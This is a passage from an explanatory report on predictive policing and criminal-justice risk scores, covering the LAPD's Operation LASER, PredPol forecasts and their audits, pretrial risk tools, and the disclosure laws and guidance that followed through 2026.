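The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019. It had told the inspector general in August that it would stop when its federal grant ran out, the Daily Herald reports. The grants had totalled $3.8 million. The department could not have continued alone because it had never obtained the model from the institute. The inspector general's criticisms, published in January 2020, are good reasons for ending the programme, but the department did not cite them.

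### Operation LASER

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used a simpler method. Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began in one police area in 2011 and had spread to 16 of 21 by 2018. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumours. Analysts read arrest reports and interview cards, picked out people who seemed to be involved in violence or guns, and gave them points. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the system:

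| Fact | Points at first | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The weights are round numbers that look more like someone's judgment of what matters than estimates from past cases. A gang member on probation with four police contacts and no arrests for violence or guns would get 14 points, while someone who is neither in a gang nor on probation but has two recent arrests for violent crimes would get 10.

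Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points as "chronic offenders". Officers then received a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, car and arrest history. The standard form warned that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. One area's bulletins instead told officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

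The inspector general visited eight areas and found that two did not use the points. Five took names from officers informally, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Across the city, the database held 637 people, 112 of whom had no points.

The best-known finding is that 44% of the chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime. That figure covers only the 255 people whose points the database broke down by category. It may also be somewhat too high, because the inspector general calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five, but under the original rule a man with six violent crimes on his record got the same five points as a man with one. Even so, about half of the 255 had no gun arrests, though the programme was meant for the most violent people in each area.

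About 53% of the people on the active list were Hispanic and 31% were Black, close to the shares among people arrested for serious violent crimes (49% and 34%). Selection for the list therefore doesn't seem to have added much to any existing racial disparity in arrests.

Being listed had little effect on many people. In about 70% of recorded attempts to check on or contact a listed person, officers failed to find him. The inspector general linked one complaint and one use of force to the programme, but could not tell whether many of the recorded stops and arrests were related to it.

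The evidence that LASER worked came mainly from the consultants who had helped design it. They credited it with cutting homicides in Newton, the first area to use it, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Violent crime there also fell relative to other areas. But these results covered one area over a short period, and homicide counts that small can vary widely by chance.

LASER also marked out zones for extra patrols. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% outside them. The department's measure of patrol time was unreliable because three zones contained police buildings, and cars parked there accounted for up to a third of the hours recorded across the city.

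The department suspended its offender database in August 2018 and began planning a version with notice and a right of appeal. Police Magazine (2019) reported that Chief Michel Moore decided in April 2019 to scrap the person-based programme instead. According to Government Technology, his spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, said the department wanted to reassess the data, which he called "inconsistent".

### PredPol's boxes

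PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold forecasts of where crime was likely to occur. Its software used the type, location, date and time of past crimes, and no information about individuals. It divided a city into boxes about 500 feet (150 metres) on each side and marked those with the highest predicted risk of crime during the next shift. The company advised officers to "get in the box" when they had no calls to answer.

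Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in a box at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-term rate, and each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary boost. θ is the expected number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how fast the boost fades. Suppose a box normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2 per day. A burglary adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which doubles the rate to 0.04. Three and a half days later, half the boost has gone and the rate is 0.03. The idea is reasonable because burglars often return to the same street.

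The researchers first tested the predictions without sending officers to the boxes. In Southwest Division, Los Angeles, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, while a police analyst's boxes contained 2.1% and random boxes would have contained about 1%. The software also did better than an analyst in two districts in Kent, England. The strongest argument for it is probably that it saves analysts' time, since those in Los Angeles each spent an hour and a half or more on their maps every day.

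They then tested whether the forecasts reduced crime. On 510 days across three Los Angeles divisions, they chose at random whether officers received the software's boxes or the analysts', and the officers did not know which they had. They reported that patrolling the software's boxes cut crime by 7.4%, compared with an estimated level without those patrols. Patrolling the analysts' boxes had no statistically significant effect.

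That result is weaker than it sounds because it compares days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, and nobody assigned patrol time at random. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they would have had less free time on days with a lot of crime. Crime would therefore have been lower on days with more patrol time even if the patrols prevented nothing. Chance could also explain the difference between the estimates for the software and the analysts. The comparison that was random showed almost no difference in Foothill Division, with 346 crimes over the 62 days when officers had the software's boxes and 347 over the 62 days when they had the analyst's.

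Two of the researchers disclosed that they had co-founded PredPol. Saunders and colleagues mention another field experiment that used a different forecasting model and found no reduction in property crime.

Officers also spent much less time in the boxes in everyday use than in the trial, where they logged an average of 20 minutes per stop. The Los Angeles inspector general examined 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019, recorded mostly by satellite tracking, and found that about 74% lasted less than a minute. Most of these were probably officers driving through, and the most visited box contained a police building.

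### The feedback argument

Critics argue that these forecasts can confirm themselves, because patrols produce some of the records used to decide where the next patrol goes. In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods, A and B, each have 100 crimes a month, and residents of each report 30 of them. A patrol finds another 20 in whichever neighbourhood it visits. By chance, A has one more report than B in the first month, so the software sends the patrol to A. From then on, A has 50 recorded crimes a month and B has 30, so the patrol keeps going to A. After a year, the records show 600 crimes in A and 360 in B, although both had the same number of crimes. Without patrols in B, the software never gets the records that would correct the mistake.

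The loop depends on patrols finding more crimes than they prevent. If the patrol scared off enough offenders to bring A's total below B's, the software would send it to B the next month. The loop also depends on the type of crime, because victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, while officers find most drug offences themselves.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, relied on this distinction. He said the company used crimes that victims had reported, and advised clients not to predict drug offences. But The Markup found that four agencies had predicted drug offences anyway, and police said the data they fed into the software included incidents reported by officers. In a 2018 paper, PredPol's founders had acknowledged the risk of a feedback loop.

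Using only victims' reports would break the loop, but the data would still be incomplete. Victims reported 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to police in 2020. White victims of violence are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and people with higher incomes report crime less often than poorer people. A forecast based on those reports will therefore understate crime in rich white neighbourhoods.

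LASER added a point for each qualifying contact with police, so officers who kept stopping a listed man could help keep him on the list. The department planned to drop that item from the revised version.

### The leaked forecasts

The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million crime forecasts that PredPol software made for 38 police agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. The software was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents and fewer white ones. Poorer neighbourhoods also had more predictions. A few neighbourhoods had more than 11,000 predictions, while many white and better-off areas went years without one. The software predicted 2,900 crimes in 29 months around one low-income housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, compared with 154 in a mostly white area four miles away.

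MacDonald replied that the software reflected reported crime and directed police to the neighbourhoods where people were most at risk of becoming victims. The dispute resembles the one over COMPAS. Unequal predictions do not prove that the software exaggerated the risk in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, since reported crime may have been higher there. The reporters also checked more than 270,000 arrests in 11 cities and found that places with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates. Either a feedback loop or accurate forecasts could produce this pattern.

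The company's founders already knew about the disparity. In their 2018 paper, they calculated that the software would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white ones. They designed an adjusted version that spread the predictions more evenly, but it matched later crime reports less accurately. The company did not adopt it, and MacDonald said the adjusted version would have reduced protection for the places with the most victims. HunchLab, a competitor, did even out the number of predictions across neighbourhoods.

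### Fewer than 100 hits in Plainfield

Two years later, the same newsroom, The Markup, compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023). Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the right box and shift. The success rate was below 0.5% overall and 0.1% for burglary.

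The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted only boxes that officers had not visited, because if an officer goes to a box and no crime happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the officer prevented the crime. Only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records to show which boxes officers had visited, and those records placed police in just 129 boxes. City officials said even those visits were coincidences.

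The Plainfield figure is the share of boxes that had a crime, so it can't be compared with the 4.7% from Los Angeles, which is the share of crimes that fell inside a box. In the Los Angeles test, the software drew 40 boxes a day for 117 days and 46 crimes fell inside them, so only about 1% of the boxes had a crime, even though the software had outperformed the analyst. Small boxes rarely have a crime in any one shift. In Plainfield, the software made about 80 predictions a day, but the city never had more than 22 reported crimes of any kind in a day, so most of the predictions were bound to fail.

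A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the software did worse than chance or than an experienced officer, but it does explain why officers lost interest. On average, an officer in Plainfield would have had to spend a whole shift in each of more than 200 boxes to be near one predicted crime. The city paid $20,500 for the software's first year. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," said Captain David Guarino, who thought the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring programme.

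### How outsiders got the records

PredPol's founders had published the equation behind its basic method, so trade secrecy mattered less here than it did for COMPAS. Outsiders lacked the names on the lists, the locations of the boxes and any record of what officers did there. Police departments held most of that information.

Some information about police risk scores and forecasting software became public through lawsuits. The *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained a version of the Strategic Subject List after a long legal dispute with the police, and reported in 2017 that it included people who had never faced a charge for violence or illegal gun possession. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, sued the New York Police Department for records about its forecasting software, and in December 2017 a state judge ordered the department to release some of them.

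A reporter discovered the PredPol forecasts by accident, according to The Markup. He typed the company's name into a search engine he had built and found a few LAPD files in an unprotected online storage folder. Looking further, he found millions of forecasts for dozens of departments. When reporters asked the 38 agencies for comment, only 13 responded. One Louisiana sheriff's office would not confirm that it used the software, and its lawyer suggested that criminals might outwit it.

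In Los Angeles, a community group called the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition asked the city's police commission for a review, and the commission assigned it to its inspector general, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. An inspector general can interview commanders and open internal databases, which reporters and defence lawyers normally can't do. But such audits are possible only where a city has an inspector general with those powers, and most of the 38 agencies' forecasts would have remained unexamined without the leak.

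### What police use now

The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Moore blamed budget cuts during the pandemic. Most of the agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021 said they had stopped too. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it had owned HunchLab since 2018.

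Forecasting has therefore become one feature of larger patrol-management products, which makes its use harder to count. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), an Oxford University overview, reports that about 38% of major police departments use or are testing predictive policing. That figure calls for some caution, because the overview also lists Geolitica as a current tool more than two years after the company closed. Some departments buy such products without the forecasts. San Ramon, California, chose Geolitica's cheapest package, which mapped where officers had been and let the department choose its own patrol locations.

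Other cities use predictions to decide what to repair. Newark, New Jersey, used risk terrain modelling, a Rutgers University method that compares crime reports with land use, and found that many serious assaults happened around vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. A wrong forecast used this way could still waste money, but it would not lead police to stop anyone.

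## Who demanded scrutiny, and what rules followed?

Civil rights groups, AI researchers and some former supporters of the tools led the demands for scrutiny, mostly between 2017 and 2020. Some wanted courts to use only tools that outsiders could inspect and test, while others opposed any use of risk scores at the bail stage. Legislators mostly responded with disclosure rules, each covering only some of the places and stages where officials use scores.

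### The coalition's six conditions

Human Rights Watch (2017) was an early opponent, arguing that pretrial reform should leave no role for the tools. In July 2018 more than 100 organisations, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, took a similar position in a shared statement. They wanted states to end money bail and release most defendants without using risk scores. Because many courts already used the scores, the groups also set six conditions:

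- Developers must design the tools to reduce racial disparities.
- A tool must never recommend detention, only immediate release or a hearing.
- No court may detain or supervise a defendant before trial without an individual, adversarial hearing.
- The report to the judge must state the chance of success on release in plain terms.
- Local communities must have a say in the tool's design and oversight, and independent researchers must retest it regularly.
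- Defence lawyers must be able to inspect the tool and challenge its results.

The third condition, an adversarial hearing, would change the most. Many bail hearings last a few minutes, and the defence lawyer may barely know the client's name. At an adversarial hearing, the lawyer could gather evidence and call witnesses. Colin Doyle, a lawyer at Harvard, told The Intercept that such a hearing "makes it taxing to incarcerate someone", so jail stops being the default.

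The coalition's legal argument appears in Upturn's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), comments that seven organisations sent to the body that writes California's court rules. They argued that a score can show, at most, that a defendant resembles a group with a higher rate of failure. They said the Constitution requires a court to decide whether detention is the only reasonable way to get this particular person back to court or keep the public safe, and a score doesn't address that question.

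The first half of this argument has the same weakness as Loomis's objection to group data. The second half is stronger, because a high score for missing court doesn't show whether a text message would solve the problem.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), now Arnold Ventures, replied on 31 July. It agreed that tools should be transparent, independently tested and designed to reduce racial disparities. But it said the coalition had misunderstood the tools, which only give judges information they can consider or ignore. Judges do formally have that choice, but Albright found that even advisory recommendations changed judges' decisions in Kentucky.

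### Ten requirements from AI researchers

In April 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 80 members, including technology companies, research laboratories and civil society groups, published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The report sets ten minimum requirements and concludes that no existing tool would meet proper standards on all of them.

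Several of the requirements concern secrecy. Governments should not use any tool whose owner relies on trade secrecy to prevent transparency, and researchers should be able to examine the data behind it. Courts should keep a permanent record of each person's inputs, so that someone else can recalculate the score, and give the defendant access to it. Each jurisdiction should also publish regular independent audits. These rules would have given Glenn Rodríguez the information he needed when he found a mistake in his COMPAS form but could not show that it mattered.

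Nearly all the experts the Partnership consulted agreed that courts should not use current tools to detain people without individual hearings. They disagreed about whether a better tool could ever justify doing so. They were more open to using scores to release people automatically, since a mistaken release doesn't put a harmless person in jail.

The Partnership also explained that supporters and opponents often fail to address each other's arguments because they compare the tools with different alternatives. A legislator can compare a tool with perfect fairness, with the best tool the data would allow, with the judges who decide now, or with other possible reforms. Supporters usually compare it with judges or cash bail. Opponents compare it with a system that releases most people and gives the rest a full hearing. A tool could easily do better than cash bail but worse than that system. The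 Partnership thought legislators should compare a tool with other possible reforms wherever they are free to choose among them.

Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) endorsed the list of principles and pointed out that the foundation had already published the PSA's factors and formula. It did not respond to the finding that no existing tool, presumably including the PSA, would meet proper standards.

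### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes sides

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore non-profit, spent years urging states to replace cash bail with risk tools, and helped persuade New Jersey to do so. In February 2020 it announced that it had been wrong. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) said that the tools depend on data shaped by structural racism and deepen the inequity, "regardless of their science, brand, or age". The institute had always opposed using scores to decide whom to detain, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

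The institute took this position even though Arnold Ventures had given it more than $500,000 since 2017, according to *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't* (Simonite, 2020). Tenille Patterson, an executive partner at the institute, said it had begun listening more to grassroots organisations, whose members called the scores "tools of harm".

When asked where the tools had failed, Patterson named New Jersey. Its jail population had fallen by nearly half after the reform, but was still about 50% Black and 30% white. These figures are a weak argument against the tools. Suppose a state had 8,000 people in jail, 4,000 of them Black and 2,400 white. If each group fell by half, the shares would stay the same, but 2,000 fewer Black people would be in jail. New Jersey's courts similarly said that the reforms had spared many Black and Hispanic defendants from detention. Still,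 the reform shrank the jail population without narrowing the racial disparity, which the institute had once expected the tools to help reduce.

The institute argued more broadly that places had succeeded because their officials wanted fewer people in jail, not because of a tool. This fits the trials in Dane County and Utah, where the PSA's effect depended heavily on the local judges and framework.

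Critics also object to the labels. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) criticizes tools for labeling people "risky" even when they are likely to succeed. The Intercept reports that in Cook County, Illinois, 99% of released defendants whom the PSA had rated high risk were not charged with a new violent crime. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, told the outlet that the statistics are very good for policy, such as deciding which kinds of defendant to release without seeing a judge. But she said they can't identify anyone dangerous enough to justify preventive detention, and the Cook County figure supports her on violent crime.

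Others also objected to the tools. Twenty-seven academics called for an end to pretrial risk assessment in July 2019, arguing that no technical fix could repair the underlying data. A Massachusetts commission rejected the tools that December, and Ohio's Supreme Court removed them from a list of proposed bail reforms in January 2020. Both cited possible racial bias.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which Arnold Ventures funds, gave a mild reply in *Pretrial Justice and Pretrial Assessment*. It conceded that adopting a tool alone "cannot and will not" bring about pretrial justice, but argued that a tool can still help as part of a wider reform. The project noted in Law360 that the American Bar Association and the Conference of Chief Justices endorse pretrial assessment on similar terms.

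### The case for keeping the tools

Researchers who study risk assessment gave a firmer answer in an open letter to the institute. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) expanded the letter in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. Cynthia Rudin was among the scholars who endorsed the letter. She is the critic of secret formulas, a position that is consistent with supporting open scores.

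They mainly argue that judges will assess risk with or without a tool. State laws direct judges to consider the charge, the criminal record and earlier missed court dates, and a judge may have only a few minutes to do it. Without a score, the same facts still influence the decision, but nobody can see how much weight each one had. They also cite Meehl and Grove's evidence that statistical predictions usually match or beat human ones. They write that "the benchmark is not perfection" but improvement on unaided judgement.

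They add that a tool is easier to fix than a judge. Pennington County, for example, could stop using the PSA score that failed for Native American defendants. Few places test their judges closely enough to find a similar failure. Validation studies have also shown that few released people commit violent crimes, typically 1% to 3% or less, and defence lawyers can cite that figure when they argue for release.

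Their evidence about what happens in court is less convincing. They report that release rates rise when judges use the results. A later trial in Utah found the same, but in Dane County the PSA led to more cash bail for high-scoring defendants. They also say that no sound evidence shows the tools widening racial disparities, because most studies lack a comparison with decisions made without a tool. Albright's Kentucky study makes that comparison and found a wider racial gap, though it measured the effect of the recommendation, not the score itself.

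The researchers agreed with much of the institute's programme, including a presumption of release and better detention hearings. They also thought all defendants should see how staff had scored them and have a chance to contest the result. People who think detention hearings should replace the scores are the least satisfied with this position.

### How SB 10 fell

California's voters had to choose between cash bail and risk scores in November 2020. Senate Bill 10, which Governor Jerry Brown had signed two years earlier, would have abolished cash bail and, KQED reports, automatically released most people arrested for misdemeanours. Courts would have used a tool to estimate many other defendants' risk of missing court or endangering the public. LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* explains that low-risk defendants would have gone home and high-risk defendants would have stayed in jail, with a chance to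 argue for release before a judge. Local court rules would have determined what happened to medium-risk defendants.

Nobody knew how many people the law would keep in jail. A panel would have set the cutoffs for low, medium and high risk after the law passed. Members of the Partnership on AI tried to estimate the law's effects but found that California had too little data on its pretrial jail population.

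The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, collected enough signatures to put the law to a referendum, Proposition 25. Other opponents were as varied as the California Peace Officers' Association, the NAACP and Human Rights Watch, according to the California Globe's *Proposition 25 Fails At Polls* (2020). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Southern California also opposed the law. HuffPost reports that it and Human Rights Watch warned about racial bias in tools built on skewed criminal justice data.

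Voters rejected the law, with 56% against, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The vote doesn't measure what Californians thought of risk scores, because the ballot tied the scores to the end of cash bail, and people who disliked both risk scores and cash bail could not vote against both. The result preserved cash bail and left counties free to keep using the tools they already had.

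### Idaho's law and SB 36

Idaho has the most direct ban on secrecy. Since July 2019, House Bill 118 has required anyone who builds or uses a pretrial risk tool in the state to open the records behind it to public inspection, auditing and testing. A party to a criminal case can see all the data and calculations behind the defendant's score, and nobody can use trade secrecy to block the request. Wisconsin's courts, by contrast, require only a warning that the weights in COMPAS are secret.

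The law has two large gaps. An early draft would have barred tools unless they were shown to be free of bias, but legislators removed that condition, so a badly biased tool is legal as long as its records are open. The law also covers only the pretrial period, so it would not help an Idaho defendant who, like Eric Loomis, faced a secret score at sentencing.

California passed Senate Bill 36 in the same year, while SB 10 was on hold. SB 36 requires county pretrial agencies to test their tools at least every three years, both for accuracy and for bias by sex, race or ethnicity. The first tests were due by July 2021. Agencies must publish the tests, along with each item in the tool and its weight. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, must report on pretrial release outcomes and possible bias.

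SB 36's testing requirements go further than those in Idaho's law, but they set no minimum accuracy for a tool. A county could publish a study showing that its tool predicts barely better than chance and keep using it. Like Idaho's law, SB 36 doesn't cover prisons or parole.

### Federal rules and a bill

The First Step Act requires the attorney general to publish the federal prison tool, PATTERN, and the results of its yearly review on the Justice Department's website. Outsiders have used this material. In September 2022 the ACLU, the Sentencing Project, defence lawyers and others advised the department on how to revise the tool. The National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* collects their comments.

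However, the Act leaves the review to the department that runs the tool. Publishing the points also doesn't reveal errors in individual files, and such errors have put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category.

In March 2024, the White House budget office issued broader rules on how federal agencies use AI. The memorandum, M-24-10, required extra safeguards for people affected by certain uses, including predictions of reoffending. Agencies had to test these systems in realistic conditions, check for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer a way to appeal.

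In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. The new memorandum kept requirements for testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals. It dropped the separate duties to look for discrimination and to notify people of adverse decisions. Without notice, people may not know that a score affected them, which makes the right to appeal less useful.

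Both memorandums apply to federal agencies in the executive branch, so they can cover PATTERN but not the federal courts' bail tool or any tool that a state or county runs.

The last federal proposal, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, is aimed at software like TrueAllele, the DNA program in Billy Ray Johnson's case. It would stop companies from using trade secrecy to withhold relevant evidence in federal criminal cases, and would have a federal agency set testing standards. Representative Mark Takano introduced it in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but each version expired without becoming law. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will also expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

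Even if it passed, the Act would do little about risk scores. It would not bind state courts, which handle most criminal cases, and its testing rules apply to software that analyses evidence of a crime. None of these laws and proposals would cover local police lists like those Chicago and Los Angeles dropped in 2019.

### California's inventory

Before anyone can test a tool, they have to know that an agency uses it. Hannah Sassaman, who worked on the Mapping Pretrial Injustice database, told The Intercept that courts turned down her requests for information and that in some places she could not find out whom to ask.

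A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, requires the Department of Technology to list each year every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use. The definition covers any system that assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so it includes advisory scores. The law names criminal justice as an example of such decisions.

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 of 204 agencies responded for the state's first list and that none of them declared a high-risk system. Yet the state's prisons had been using COMPAS for at least a decade, according to *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters article published by LAist. CalMatters reporters had pointed out at the time that the corrections department was known to use software to predict prisoners' behaviour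 after release.

In June 2026 the second list named six systems in use, three of them in corrections. Little seems to have changed in the prisons in the meantime, but the technology department had begun interviewing agencies about their answers. For the first list, it had mostly emailed them a form and reminders. The episode suggests that a disclosure law needs someone to check the replies. Each agency still decides for itself whether its systems meet the definition.

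The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* describes the three corrections systems:

- COMPAS uses a 74-question interview to decide which rehabilitation programmes a prisoner needs.
- The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) uses age, sex and criminal record to predict a felony arrest within three years of release, on a scale of 1 to 5.
- The Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System recommends how to punish parole violations and whether to end someone's parole early.

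A prisoner with a CSRA score of 5 can't join the state's community reentry programmes, and officers supervise him as "High Control" after his release. The parole system also uses the score as an input, so one mistake in his criminal record can affect his place in a programme, his supervision, his punishment for a violation and the date his parole ends.

The inventory also records how people can contest a result:

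| System | Person affected | Way to contest the result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prisoner | None listed, though staff can override the score |
| CSRA, calculated automatically | Prisoner or person on parole | Appeal to the county that reported the criminal record |
| CSRA, calculated by hand | Prisoner or person on parole | Appeal within the corrections department |
| Parole violation system | Person on parole | None listed, though staff can override the recommendation |
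| Turnitin, which flags AI-written essays | University student | Present evidence and ask for an independent review |
| Unemployment fraud detection | Benefit claimant | Take the case to an administrative law judge |

The corrections department says it can't change an automatic CSRA score. An appeal to the county makes sense if the county reported a conviction that never happened, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the software misread a correct record or the tool gives too much weight to an old offence. A prisoner with convictions from several counties might have to deal with each of them.

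Under "contestation" in the inventory's entry for COMPAS, the corrections department says that a counsellor who thinks the score is wrong can override it. This leaves the decision to the counsellor and gives the prisoner no right to challenge the score. On paper, a student accused of using a chatbot to write an essay has a clearer way to contest the accusation than a prisoner has to contest a COMPAS score. Prisoners may be able to use general grievance procedures, but the inventory doesn't mention any for COMPAS.

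The department also says that the CSRA is a "second opinion" on COMPAS, since staff can see whether the two agree. This is a poor check because the department uses COMPAS mainly to measure needs and the CSRA to predict arrests, and a person can have serious needs and a low risk of arrest.

The inventory mentions validation studies but not their results, and it omits the tools' weights, their error rates by race and the number of people scored. The law also exempts the courts and does not cover county agencies, so the inventory excludes the bail tools that SB 36 regulates. As a result, Californians can look up the weights of the tools that counties use before trial, but not those of COMPAS, which is used in prison.

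Senate Bill 1248 would have gone beyond disclosure by barring state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system, but LAist reports that it died in the legislature's appropriations process in May 2026. The bill might not have changed much in corrections, because the department already describes its scores as recommendations to staff.

### The 2026 task force

The newest guidance is voluntary. The Council on Criminal Justice, a non-partisan think tank, set up a task force on AI led by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas. Its members include police executives, technology developers, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people. The council's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), published in March, takes an agency through five phases, from defining the problem to monitoring a system already in use.

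In the first phase, an agency has to say what problem it wants to solve and why a tool would solve it better than alternatives such as a policy change, more training or more staff. The Partnership on AI preferred a similar comparison with other reforms in 2019. The agency then checks the proposed use against a list of prohibited uses and rates the system's risks and opportunities as low or substantial.

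If the agency goes ahead, the task force wants it to rely on independent tests rather than the vendor's claims, especially when a mistake could lead to wrongful detention. Contracts should give the agency rights to its data, allow audits and let the agency end the contract if the tool performs badly. The agency should reassess the tool at least once a year, and staff must have the authority to override it. The task force gives separate instructions to agencies reviewing a tool they already use.

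Contract terms may be the most practical part of this advice. A county can't easily force a vendor to reveal a formula after buying the product, but it can refuse to buy without the right to test the product. A large state has more bargaining power than a small county, and the task force acknowledges that small agencies may lack the expertise to follow its advice. It doesn't say who should help them, or which courts, legislators or outside groups should check whether agencies comply.

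In September 2026 the task force tested the framework on three hypothetical cases. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) covers police reports drafted by AI, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify state prisoners. The prison case is about how the tools affect safety, living conditions, access to services and preparation for release. The task force did not include a case on bail, the stage that had divided reformers most.
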